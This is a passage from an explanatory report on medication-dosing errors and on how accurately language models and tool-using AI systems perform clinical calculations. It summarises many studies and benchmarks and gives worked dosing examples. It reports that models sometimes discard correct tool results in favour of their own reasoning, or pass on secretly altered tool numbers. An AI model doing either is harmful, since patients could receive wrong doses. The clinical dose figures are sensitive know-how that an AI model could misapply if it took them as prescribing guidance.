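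Real prescribing varies even more. In the study of suggested doses, doctors accepted about a third of the suggestions unchanged. In 11,322 of some 27,300 orders, the daily total they prescribed differed from the suggested one by more than 50%. Some of these orders may have been mistakes, but doctors surely don't get four in ten orders wrong, so limits set 50% either side of the suggested dose would have produced a great many false alarms.

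More information can ease this trade-off. If the software in the example had each child's condition, it could apply 15 mg/kg to most children and 30 mg/kg to the few who need more, and it would catch all 100 errors without a false alarm. In the study by Stultz and colleagues, alerts most often missed errors because there were no separate ranges for different conditions. The hospital had already customised its rules, but this had raised the detection rate only from 54.1% to 60.3%. Using ranges by condition also requires someone to record the condition with each order, which takes time and can be done incorrectly.

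### Justified and unjustified overrides

Alert fatigue means responding less to warnings after seeing many irrelevant ones. The usual evidence for it is the high share of alerts that doctors override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 82% and 96.8% of dose alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) counted 4.4 million alerts in two Saudi hospitals over two and a half years, most of them about duplicate drugs. Doctors overrode 97.8% of the 491,830 dose-range alerts.

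Doctors can override most alerts and still be paying attention. If only 8% of alerts are justified, a doctor who always judged them correctly would override 92% of them. To tell whether doctors are ignoring alerts, we also need to know how many overrides were wrong.

In the studies of dose alerts that Poly's review covered, reviewers judged between 43.9% and 88.8% of overrides appropriate. In one intensive care study, doctors heeded 7 of every 100 alerts, rightly overrode about 83 and wrongly overrode about 10. In another, they heeded 3, rightly overrode about 43 and wrongly overrode about 54. The override rates were almost the same, at 93% and 96.8%, but doctors in the second study wrongly overrode five times as many alerts. Part of the difference may come from the reviewers, who had to decide, for example, whether a doctor's promise to monitor the patient was enough to justify an override.

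Alsaidan and colleagues checked a sample of 36 overridden dose-range alerts and judged 32 of the overrides appropriate. The sample is small, but if it was typical, doctors at the two hospitals wrongly overrode more than 50,000 dose-range alerts during the study.

The reasons doctors entered suggest that many were not thinking about the alerts. For 37.7% of all overrides, they chose the menu option indicating that no reason was selected. They rarely typed a reason, and 68% of those they typed were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". The Saudi system prompted doctors for a reason every time, and they probably learned to get through the prompt as fast as possible. The doctor and pharmacist in the Septra case had learned the same habit.

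Some evidence suggests that doctors are not simply worn down by each extra alert. Dexheimer, Kirkendall and colleagues (2017) found in *The effects of medication alerts on prescriber response in a pediatric hospital* that seeing more alerts in one day did not directly make doctors less likely to respond. They concluded that the number of alerts plays a role, but that reducing it is unlikely to work by itself. Doctors may instead learn over months which kinds of alert are useless. Consistent with this, Lau, Mollenkopf and colleagues (2013) found in *Evaluation of medication dose alerts in pediatric inpatients* that alerts about doses below the minimum were less useful to doctors than those about doses above the maximum. Alerts stating that no dosing guideline existed gave doctors nothing to act on and had no effect on what they did.

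Some doctors trust the software too much. At Duke, doctors soon grew used to the suggested doses and worried when a drug had none. Ferranti and colleagues write that staff expected the computer to prevent any bad decision, and the hospital had to remind them to think about each dose. Doctors who expect this may take the absence of an alert as approval. In the hospital that Stultz and colleagues studied, about 40% of dosing errors triggered no alert.

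### What a hard stop can cost

If doctors readily override soft stops, the obvious alternative is to block the order. The best evidence on the effects of blocking orders comes from a randomised trial of an alert for a drug interaction, not a dose. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar, Aberra and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert meant to stop doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic sold as Septra, because the combination can cause dangerous bleeding.

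The trial assigned 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to an alert that was almost a hard stop or to the usual practice. An alert counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. By this measure, the almost-hard-stop alert was about four times as effective as the usual practice.

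After six months, the university's review board, which protects research participants, stopped the trial. Four patients who needed a drug immediately had waited too long for it, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four was harmed.

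Four delays in 194 alerts is about one in 50. Whether this is too many depends on how many bleeds the alert prevented, which the ten-minute measure cannot show. The board's caution is understandable, because the alert was new and directly caused the delays. But patients are also harmed when doctors ignore a soft stop, and those patients are harder to identify.

A hard stop on a dose should cause fewer delays than one on a drug interaction, since the doctor can order the same drug in a smaller amount. It can still delay treatment, though. In the intensive care study by Balasuriya and colleagues, doctors cancelled the order after 64% of hard stops. Many presumably entered a corrected order straight away, but even a short wait can harm a child in intensive care.

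The share of real alarms matters more for hard stops than for soft ones. If the hospital that Stultz and colleagues studied had made every alert a hard stop, it would have blocked about eleven correct orders for every wrong one. It makes more sense to block only doses so extreme that almost no child could need them, such as most tenfold overdoses, and to use soft stops for other out-of-range doses.

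### Making alerts worth reading

This division into tiers is one of the main remedies for alert fatigue. Another version sends alerts first to a pharmacist, who contacts the doctor only about those that matter. In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System Used by a Clinical Pharmacy Team*, pharmacists judged 44.8% of critical alerts relevant, compared with 28.6% of all alerts. Doctors accepted 72.2% of the pharmacists' advice about overdoses. A pharmacist's phone call is harder to dismiss than a box on a screen, but it takes up the pharmacist's time, and alerts were appealing partly because they cost little.

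Hospitals can also remove rules that doctors have good reason to ignore. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals and its application* describes a short set of rules based on a large hospital's own records. Pharmacists adjusted the rules as they saw which alerts doctors overrode, and doctors revised 85% of the orders the set flagged. Another selective system, described in *OntoPharma*, raised 823 alerts for 1,046 patients. Doctors accepted 46.6% of its alerts about maximum doses, a far higher share than in most of the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed. Neither percentage measures how many errors the shorter lists of rules missed.

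*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a Dutch-led review by Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024), cites a study in which intensive care units kept only the drug interaction alerts that mattered for their patients. The number of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12%. The improvement is modest, but it came from showing doctors fewer warnings, as one would expect if irrelevant alerts had been distracting them from the important ones.

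The wording of alerts could improve too. *Alert design in the real world* (2025) examined the most frequent pop-up alerts at nine American academic health systems for children. Most stated their purpose, but only 2 to 20% explained what might happen if the doctor did nothing.

The newest remedy is machine learning, which learns patterns from past records instead of following rules written by experts. Some of these systems look for orders that are unusual for the patient, while others predict which alerts a doctor will act on and hide the rest. Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies of such systems in hospitals up to May 2023. The share of alarms that were real ranged from 9% to 100% across systems. Hospitals had put only two of the ten into practice. No study had tested its system on data from elsewhere, even though prescribing habits differ between hospitals and an order that is unusual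 in one may be routine in another.

If doctors habitually override an alert when they shouldn't, a system that learns from their responses will stop showing it. Training on known errors avoids this problem, but errors are rare and someone has to find them first. A Korean team that built a system for children's prescriptions had 1,609 errors and 137,802 normal prescriptions to work with.

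## How often language models miscalculate, and at which step

Apps, double checks and alerts take money, time or attention, but they are worthwhile because staff make so many mistakes. Most of the effort spent checking a language model's arithmetic would be wasted if the model hardly ever miscalculated. The best reason to think some models rarely do comes from a direct comparison with nurses. In the summer of 2024, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues gave nine questions about children's doses to 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards and to three models (*Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, 2025). The nurses averaged about 93 out of 100. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.0 scored 100, while Llama 3 8B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, scored 66. The models took between 16 and 75 seconds. The nurses averaged 27 minutes, although their times varied so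 much that a few had probably left the survey open while they did something else.

The two winning models are now more than two years old, and their successors are much stronger. But nine questions can't tell us much. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the average nurse and gets each question right 93.1% of the time. The chance that it answers all nine correctly is:

0.931⁹ ≈ 0.53

So a model no better than the average nurse would get a perfect score about half the time, and two such models would both get one more than a quarter of the time. Llama's score of 66 is better evidence than the perfect scores. It presumably means six right answers out of nine, and a model as good as the average nurse would do that badly only about 2% of the time.

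GPT-4o also did worse on a broader task. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* tested four AI tools on 60 children's prescriptions, asking them to find wrong doses and wrong choices of drug. GPT-4o got 76.7% right in English. The task required a good deal of clinical knowledge as well as calculation, so this result doesn't contradict the perfect score, but it does show that the perfect score is weak evidence of skill at prescribing in general.

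### When the model has to supply the rule

Another test, published in June 2024, had almost the opposite result. In *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, Suppan, Fubini and colleagues asked three chatbots for the largest safe dose of a local anaesthetic in ten invented cases. ChatGPT exceeded the limit in nine of the ten, giving about three times the safe dose on average (198% above it). Microsoft's Copilot exceeded it in six of nine. Google's Gemini often declined to give a dose and recommended asking a specialist.

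The difference is probably due to the dosing rule the chatbots had to follow. Calculation questions for nurses usually state the ordered dose and the strength of the drug, so nurses mainly have to convert units and do arithmetic. Suppan and colleagues judged the chatbots by a rule with several steps. It bases the dose on the lower of the patient's ideal and actual weights, capped at 70 kg. It then cuts the dose by 20% if the patient is at least 70 years old, is pregnant or has one of several other risk factors, and by 30% if two or more of these apply.

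Take a 72-year-old who weighs 90 kg, has an ideal weight of 75 kg and is to get a drug with a limit of 3 mg/kg. Many anaesthetists would simply multiply the actual weight by the limit:

90 × 3 = 270 mg

The longer rule gives:

70 × 3 × 0.8 = 168 mg

The first answer is 61% higher than the second, even though the multiplication is correct in both. Since no single rule has been adopted everywhere, some of the "unsafe" doses would look ordinary to some doctors. But an average excess of 198% is too large to come from the simpler rule alone, so the chatbots must have made other mistakes too.

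Free chatbots still had difficulty choosing doses in 2025. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six of them for antibiotic doses in three cases of kidney failure, two of them in children on continuous dialysis. Agreement with published doses ranged from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, which specialises in medical literature. These cases are hard, and experts often recommend a range of doses for them.

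One of the answers also contained a tenfold error. For a toddler weighing 10 kg, Claude proposed 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day as a continuous infusion and wrote that this was 13 to 17 mg/kg per hour, when it is actually 1.3 to 1.7 mg/kg per hour. The daily dose was also wrong, at half the recommended amount or less. Most of the response consisted of sensible, correctly worked equations, and Hambrick and colleagues worry that these would lead a hurried reader to trust the dose.

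### MedCalc-Bench and its answer key

Until recently, researchers mostly used MedCalc-Bench to measure how well language models do medical calculations. Each of its 1,047 test questions consists of a patient's notes, often several paragraphs long, and a request for one number, such as an estimate of kidney function or a stroke risk score. The questions cover 55 calculators from MDCalc, a website that doctors use. The model has to find the right values in the notes, remember the formula and do the calculation. An answer within 5% of the reference counts as correct.

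Early scores were low partly because the models had to do all of this at once. *From Scores to Steps* reports that GPT-4o answered 14% of the equation-based questions correctly when it gave only the final number, and 44% when it wrote out its working, even though the grading was then stricter.

The main contribution of *From Scores to Steps* was stricter grading. The paper first removed 108 faulty or outdated questions, then used a language model to judge each step of an answer separately. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right. GPT-4o scored 62.7% under the original grading and 43.6% under the new one.

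Some of that fall came from answers that were close to the right number but had been reached by a wrong method. Some came from rounding, because the new tolerance was as small as 0.005, while the old one was 5%. The judge also made mistakes. On a sample of 46 questions, it agreed with doctors on 90% of the formulas but only 78% of the extracted values. The doctors agreed with each other on 85% of both.

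The reference answers had a worse problem. To save labour, MedCalc-Bench used GPT-3.5 to match notes with questions, GPT-4 to extract the values, and scripts to compute the results. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to recompute the answers with web search and the ability to run code. The model worked on each question five times, and a new answer counted only if at least four runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came close.

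In 220 cases the recomputed answer differed from the original reference by more than the test's tolerance. Another 66 questions had no answer, because the notes lacked a necessary value or the formula didn't suit the patient. Together these are 27.3% of the test. Doctors then worked through 50 of the most disputed cases without seeing either answer. They agreed with the recomputed answer in 37 cases and with the original reference in 10.

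Some of the mistakes resemble ones made in hospitals. GPT-4 had apparently entered a patient's haemoglobin value as albumin, a different blood protein, giving an albumin level no living person could have. A script for scoring a patient's level of consciousness counted one part of the score twice. One question applied a correction meant for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

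Other references were wrong only under some guidelines. Doctors convert doses of different opioids into equivalent amounts of morphine to compare their strength. Before 2023, the conversion factor in American federal guidance for methadone doses above 60 mg a day was 12. It is now 4.7. For 80 mg a day, the old factor gives 960 mg of morphine and the new one gives 376 mg. Some American states still appear to use the older factor, so a model may be marked wrong for following the current federal guideline.

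If all the suspect references are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 73%, so a score of 62.7% would be much closer to the maximum than it appears. The regraded score of 43.6% has the same weakness, because *From Scores to Steps* removed 108 questions, while Ye and colleagues found 286 suspect ones. MedCalc-Bench's makers have since released corrected versions. The older results show that models of 2024 were unreliable at this work, but they are of little use for estimating how unreliable.

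### A test with computed answers

Nusrat's *MedPhysBench* avoids these problems. Ordinary code computes every reference answer, and a second program, written from the same specification, gave the same results on 60,000 questions. The test also uses a secret key to generate new numbers, so the questions cannot have been in any model's training data.

Four of the ten kinds of calculation are for radiotherapy, and two each are for scans, radioactive drugs, and the shielding of treatment and X-ray rooms. Each kind has three levels. First-level questions supply all the data for a basic calculation. Second-level questions need several steps and at least one unit conversion, and don't state the formula. Third-level questions are complete clinical tasks, such as working out a treatment machine's output from raw instrument readings. The tolerance is between 0.5 and 2%, much tighter than in most studies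 of children's doses.

Ten models answered 600 questions each, and two others, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were given 300 each to save money. None of the twelve could use a calculator or run code.

| Model | All calculations | Clinical tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.0% |
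| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.5% | 87.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.0% | 79.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.7% | 73.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.8% | 65.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.5% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 12.5% |

This supports the fourth view much more strongly than nine questions about doses do. The top four models did long calculations almost perfectly, without the tools most users would give them. The differences between them could easily be due to chance.

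Claude Fable 5.1's score is misleading because it counts missing answers as wrong. The provider's filter blocked 15 of the model's 300 responses as suspected hacking material, and another 11 broke off before reaching an answer. Blocked responses are a nuisance, but they can't lead to a wrong dose. Of the questions the model answered, it got 98.5% right.

The lower half of the table matters to hospitals that must run a model themselves because they can't send patients' data to an outside company. All five models of that kind in the table scored below 90%. A better one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, answered all 60 of its trial questions correctly but was too expensive to run on the whole test.

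Medical physicists haven't taken the test under the same conditions, so its results can't show that the best models outperform them. The test also supplies every input, so a model never has to find a number in a patient's record or notice that one is wrong.

### What the best models still got wrong

The top four models gave 2,100 answers between them, and the five real errors among these are worth looking at one by one.

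Three errors were misplaced decimal points in answers whose digits were otherwise correct. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a radiation dose of 0.07499 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) when the answer was 0.7499. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 6.828 instead of 0.6828 and, on another question, 13.32 instead of 1.332.

All three slips occurred in the same kind of question, at the second level, where the model calculates a dose from the charge an instrument has collected. A typical reading is around 15 billionths of a coulomb, and the calibration factor is around 50 million gray per coulomb, so it is easy to lose a power of ten when multiplying them. The clinical version of the task uses the same quantities, but none of the four models made a decimal slip there. This may be luck, but it may also help that the final answer in that version is nearly always close to 1, so a result of 10 would look strange, much as an unusual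 dose stands out on an adult ward.

Three slips in 2,100 answers is one in 700, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 240 to one in 3,400. One in 700 is low for a single calculation, but it would produce many errors in a hospital. The children's hospital in Cincinnati recorded about 1.3 million drug orders in seven months, which at that rate would include roughly 1,900 tenfold errors. The real number would probably be smaller, because most children's doses take less calculation than these answers did.

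The other two errors, both by Claude Opus 5.5, were in the rule it applied. In one, it used a reference temperature of 20 °C, which is correct under an international protocol, but the American protocol named in the question uses 22 °C. The result was off by 0.7%. In the other, it left out a correction for distance, and the result was off by 3%.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the same correction almost every time. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance from its source. In one of the test's public examples, technicians have calibrated the machine at a point 101.5 cm from the source, while the tumour is 100 cm away. The tumour therefore gets more radiation than the calibration figure suggests, by a factor of:

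(101.5 ÷ 100)² = 1.030

The machine should deliver 307.7 monitor units, a measure of its radiation output. Without the correction, the calculation gives 317.0, a 3% overdose at each of the patient's 30 sessions.

Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers to 19 of 20 questions of this type fit that omission, with overdoses of 3 to 6.5%. In five of them the model wrote that the treatment needed no such correction, and in the other 14 it never mentioned one. Nusrat then reran the questions with the model set to reason for longer, and it still left out the correction in 14 of 20. Some machines are calibrated at the tumour's distance and need no correction. The model was applying a rule from that setting in a different one, like the nurse who remembers the old guideline for epinephrine.

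### Numerical work outside medicine

Tests in other fields found a similar mixture of errors, although the overall scores need careful reading. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of October 2025 on 500 everyday calculations in areas such as finance, physics and health. The models got 45% to 63% right. Rounding accounted for 35% of the errors and miscalculation for 33%.

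An answer counted as correct only if it matched every digit that an online calculator displayed. One question asked how much $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. ChatGPT-5 answered $53,908.65 instead of $53,892.27 and was marked wrong, although it was off by only 0.03%. A dose that accurate would pass any test in this field. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes the calculator, which has an interest in chatbots doing badly. Still, some of the other errors were real, such as confusing yearly and monthly interest rates.

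*FinVeriQA* (2026) examined calculations from company accounts and found errors that are much easier to miss. Mistral-7B, an old, small model, answered every question with a number and was right 29% of the time. It turned a fall of 30.42% into a rise of 31.48%, and earnings of $3.13 a share into $0.32. A newer small model, Ministral 3 8B, got 72% right. Whenever it got a change between two figures wrong, it had dropped the minus sign, turning a fall of 11.30 into a rise of 11.30. A limit on the size of the answer would not catch this error, because the size is correct.

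### Which step fails

*From Scores to Steps* gives the most detailed count of errors by step, for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The judge found 2,460 errors in the model's answers to 940 MedCalc-Bench questions, often several in the same answer. The errors divide among the first four steps of a calculation as follows.

| Step | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: wrong, missing or misinterpreted values | 914 | 37% |
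| Rule: wrong formula, or an adjustment for sex, age and so on left out | 905 | 37% |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 8% |
| Arithmetic and rounding | 437 | 18% |

About three quarters of the errors occurred before the model converted or multiplied anything. In 308 cases, it calculated without a value that the formula required. A dosing program would not calculate a dose if the weight field were empty.

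*FinAuditing* (2025), a test on company filings, found nearly the reverse. For most models, 70 to 83% of failures were calculation errors, and only about 10 to 27% came from picking the wrong figures. The filings show which figures add up to which total, so the model had less need to remember a formula. A test mostly finds errors in the steps it leaves to the model, which explains much of the disagreement about where models fail. When researchers supply the formula, for example, models make fewer errors in choosing one.

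Models can also make small arithmetic errors. In an example from Krohn-Grimberghe, GLM-4.7 had to raise 0.9938 to the 53rd power as part of a longer calculation and got 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. That error is only 0.7%, but combined with other small errors it pushed the final result outside the 5% tolerance.

People and models differ most in unit conversion. The nursing students studied by Wennberg-Capellades and colleagues got units wrong far more often than arithmetic, while Llama 3.1 8B made half as many unit errors as arithmetic errors. In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat compared models' wrong answers with those that 97 known mistakes would produce. The twelve mistakes that matched most often were mainly missing corrections or wrong versions of a formula, and none was a unit conversion. A matching answer doesn't prove that the model made that mistake, but the pattern is plausible because training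 text contains far more conversions from milligrams to micrograms than examples of any local calibration convention.

Language models and people make some of the same mistakes. Seven wrong answers in *MedPhysBench* were consistent with using the dose for a whole course of radiotherapy instead of the dose for one session. The same kind of mistake killed Betsy Lehman, whose doctor's order gave the total dose for four days.

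### Random slips and systematic errors

When choosing a check, whether an error would recur matters more than the step at which it occurs. A model might well avoid a random slip on a second attempt, but it repeats a systematic error whenever it is given the same kind of question.

Nusrat ran the five cheapest models through the test again a day later, which makes it possible to roughly separate the two. The table shows how each model did in the second run on the questions it failed in the first.

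| Model | Failed at first | Right the second time | Wrong again, different answer | Wrong again, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 39 | 19 | 8 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86 | 28 | 51 | 7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 91 | 21 | 44 | 26 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 141 | 35 | 82 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 399 | 40 | 269 | 90 |

Asking again and comparing the answers would have exposed between 69 and 92% of the errors, depending on the model. In the other cases, the model gave the same wrong answer twice, so the comparison would have missed the error. A model can also get a question wrong after first getting it right, as GPT-6 Luna did on 25 questions in the second run.

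The table understates how often models rely on a misconception, because a model can apply the same wrong rule twice and make an arithmetic error once. GPT-6 Luna used the wrong version of one correction in all 20 of its clinical calibration tasks. In most of them it also made a second error that pushed the result the other way. Seven of the 20 answers passed, but four of those contained both errors, which cancelled out, so checking only the result would have missed them.

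Randomness also affects steps other than arithmetic. Hambrick and colleagues gave the same chatbot the same case three times. On average, ChatGPT's highest recommended daily dose was almost six times its lowest, while OpenEvidence's was one and a half times its lowest. In these cases, the chatbot chose a different treatment each time.

The tenfold slips of the best models look random, but nobody has tested this, since Nusrat repeated the test only on the cheap models. One reason to doubt it is that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 put the decimal point in the same wrong place on the same question. Perhaps some combinations of numbers make the slip more likely, at least in models from the same company.

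Hospital staff also make both kinds of error. A nurse who hits a key twice has made a slip and would probably get it right next time, while one who has learned the wrong rule will repeat the error until somebody notices. People make more slips when they are tired or interrupted. Neither happens to a model, and its slips seem to depend on the type of calculation.

Systematic errors also spread further when they come from a model. One nurse's misconception affects that nurse's patients, and a colleague who trained elsewhere may not share it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 would make the same mistake in every department that used it, as would happen with a wrong entry in a dosing program's table. A similar accident has already happened in radiotherapy, without a language model. According to Nusrat, one department's planning software applied a distance correction, and staff then applied it again by hand.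 Every patient treated with the affected technique got too little radiation.

The two kinds of error need different checks. A tenfold slip is rare and large, so a dose limit or a second calculation has a good chance of catching it. Testing the model beforehand is of little use, because a hospital would need about 2,100 test questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one slip that happens once in 700 calculations.

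Claude Sonnet 5.5's missing correction, by contrast, leads to a 3% overdose, which is well within any sensible dose limit, and asking the same model again would usually produce the same error. But a single test question of the right type, with a known answer, would have exposed it 19 times out of 20. The model scored 93.7% overall even though it fails almost every time at one particular task. Nusrat therefore advises departments to test a model on the calculations they plan to use it for, as they would with any other clinical software.

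## Whether calculators and code remove a model's numerical errors

A hospital might avoid both random slips and systematic errors by having the model read the patient's notes and ordinary software calculate the dose. Dosing apps already do this calculation for nurses, and they prevented most preparation errors in the Swiss trials.

### A form instead of an answer

For the 8 kg child in the earlier example, a hospital can have a model fill in a form instead of asking it how much epinephrine to draw up. The form has four fields: the drug (epinephrine), the route (vein), the weight (8 kg) and the strength of the solution (0.1 mg/mL). Software sends the form back if a field is empty, if the route is not on its list, or if the weight is in millilitres. Once the form passes, fixed code multiplies 8 kg by 0.01 mg/kg, applies the 1 mg maximum and divides by 0.1 mg/mL. The software then puts the result,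 0.8 mL, into the answer, so the model cannot change it.

These are forcing functions, because the model gets no result until it meets the conditions. Llama 3.1 8B calculated without a required value in 308 cases, which a form like this would have prevented. The form needs a way to mark a value as missing, or the model may make one up. A form would also have helped Claude Sonnet 5.5, which kept leaving out the distance correction in radiotherapy. If the distance is a required field and the code applies the correction, the model can't omit the correction as unnecessary.

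In *MedCalc-Pro*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind on medical calculations. Its software checks that no value is missing, that types and units are right, and that categories come from the allowed list. The system then reviews the values against the patient's notes. If a value fails either step, the model extracts the values again. Without the checks and the review, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 53.4% on questions that needed several calculators. It fell from 75.8% to 64.5% on questions where one calculator's result feeds into another, a difference of only seven questions out of 62. The researchers removed the checks and the review together, so we can't tell which helped more.

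### When the model can overrule the code

The last step, keeping the model away from the result, is easy to neglect. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied openly available models that write and run code to solve maths problems. In 40 to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the program's result, and in more than half of those conflicts the model followed its reasoning. In one example the program returned the right answer, 17, and the model answered 18. For every model on every test, the model had ignored a correct result in at least 15% of the errors.

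Models often pass on a faulty tool's wrong numbers, even on problems they can solve without it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 300 arithmetic problems, secretly altering the numbers the code returned. The models passed on the wrong number 35.5% of the time on average when the alteration was at most twofold, and 24.5% of the time when it was between twofold and about a hundredfold, a range that includes tenfold errors. The models could solve most of the problems without the tool, and on those they still passed on numbers altered by at most twofold 33.5% of the time.

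The models differed greatly, from about 5% to 60% for the smaller alterations, so a hospital could choose one that accepts tool results less readily. But on this evidence, models are generally bad at distinguishing when to rely on a tool. Having software insert the result prevents the model from discarding a correct number, but also from rejecting a wrong one, so the code has to be right.

### Supplying the formula

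A calculation tool may help partly by supplying the formula, as well as by doing the arithmetic. An experiment in Krohn-Grimberghe's audit of MedCalc-Bench separated these two effects. In its "open-book" condition, the model received the calculator's specification with the question. The specification lists the formula or scoring rules, the inputs and their units, but the model still had to find the values in the notes and work out the answer.

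On the 1,100 questions of a corrected version of the test, the score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. GLM-4.7, tested on a quarter of the questions, rose from 36.0% to 85.5%. GLM-4.6V's higher starting score may be misleading, because the model could run code and may have done so without being told to. Guidance on how to extract the values and calculate step by step made little further difference.

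To estimate how much better a stronger model would do, Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2-Thinking the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong with the specification and the guidance. With web search and other tools, it answered 140 of them correctly. If it could also answer everything that GLM-4.6V got right, its score would be:

(902 + 140) ÷ 1,100 = 94.7%

Of the 58 remaining failures, 29 looked like real errors by the model. The other 29 came from faulty reference answers or ambiguous questions, and counting those as correct gives 97.4%. The range of 95 to 97% is an estimate because GPT-5.2-Thinking was never run on the whole test.

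The gain of 30 points or more shows how often these models had failed because they lacked the right formula. It probably overstates what a hospital would gain, because the specifications came from the same code that produced the original reference answers. A model that followed a wrong specification could still be marked correct, except where Krohn-Grimberghe had corrected the reference answer.

### Who writes the code

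A model that is given the formula still has to do the arithmetic, unless a program does it instead. People can write a fixed program for each calculation in advance, or the model can write a new program for each case. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, compared both methods on the corrected MedCalc-Bench. Their library of fixed programs covers 22 of the benchmark's 55 calculators, or 440 of its 1,100 questions. The table gives rounded results on those 440 questions for Qwen2.5-32B, a medium-sized open model.

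| Who finds the values, supplies the formula and calculates | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and formula supplied, model does the arithmetic | 91.5% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Values and formula supplied, model writes a program | 98.6% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Model finds the values, fixed program calculates | 97.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Model finds the values, recalls the formula and writes a program | 57.5% | 41.2% | 1.2% |

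The system in the third row is closest to the form described above. The model had to find the values itself, yet the system answered only about one question in 200 wrongly. It refused to answer four times as often as it gave a wrong answer, as a forcing function should. However, the 22 calculators all deal with laboratory results, body measurements or dates. None is a risk score, which would require the model to judge, for example, whether a patient's history counts as "slightly suspicious".

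The last row shows that code alone does not prevent errors. Running a program guarantees correct arithmetic, but the model was still wrong in 41% of cases when it also had to find the values and remember the formula. Programs also help a weaker model less. Over the whole test, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.3% when it wrote programs and 72.0% when it did the arithmetic itself, a difference that could be due to chance.

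When the models wrote a program for a single case, they sometimes converted a value that was already in the right unit or picked the neighbouring band in a scoring table, even when they had the right formula and values. A well-tested fixed program avoids both errors because its author settled the conversions and bands in advance.

### A tool built once and reused

Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*. A strong model writes each program once, and the system reuses it for every patient.

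The system first searches websites such as MDCalc for the calculator's rules and turns them into a list of required inputs with their permitted units and categories. GPT-5.5 writes a program from these rules, and the system runs it on eight examples with known answers. If any results are wrong, the system shows GPT-5.5 the errors and gives it up to four rounds to repair the program. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then reads each patient's notes and fills in the required inputs, and the stored program does the calculation.

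This system got 86.7% of the 1,100 questions right. The same small model, with the same kind of extra training, got 69.5% when it answered directly. Removing the list of inputs and the worked examples from the form-filling step cut the system's score to 79.2%. When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs from memory, without the web search and the repairs, the system scored 73.3% and lost most of its advantage over direct answers.

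The system still gave 146 wrong answers, 80 of them because the small model had misread the notes. It extracted 97.5% of values correctly, but the average calculator needs six, and one wrong value can make the result wrong. For example, one patient was taking atorvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol, but the model did not count high cholesterol as a risk factor. The program correctly added the points it was given, but the heart risk score came to 4 instead of 5. In the other 66 cases, the values were right, and the error came from the program or from how it rounded or presented the result.

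These gains come from a small model, and stronger ones have less to gain. Zhong and colleagues quote a score of 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing and running its own code, almost the same as the score for their whole system. The fixed parts can help a strong model too, though the evidence is weaker. *LabFactory* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of 55 calculators that Claude Opus 5 built in about 12 hours. A language model finds each value and the passage that supports it, and software flags implausible values and units for rechecking. Another model, judging the system's answers on 1,100 notes, accepted 94.5% of them, while strict text matching accepted 87.6%. Harmless formatting differences probably explain some of that gap, but a lenient judge could explain some of it too. The system is one of ten that the researchers chose to report because they had beaten a preset score,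 so it is weak evidence of how often such projects succeed.

### Right code, wrong weight

Misreading the notes was the larger source of error in Zhong's system, and the one that better code cannot fix. Suppose the fixed program for epinephrine is perfect, but the 8 kg child's notes give the weight in pounds or list more than one weight. The table shows what can happen when a model fills in the weight.

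| Notes | Model enters | Dose | Does a unit check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
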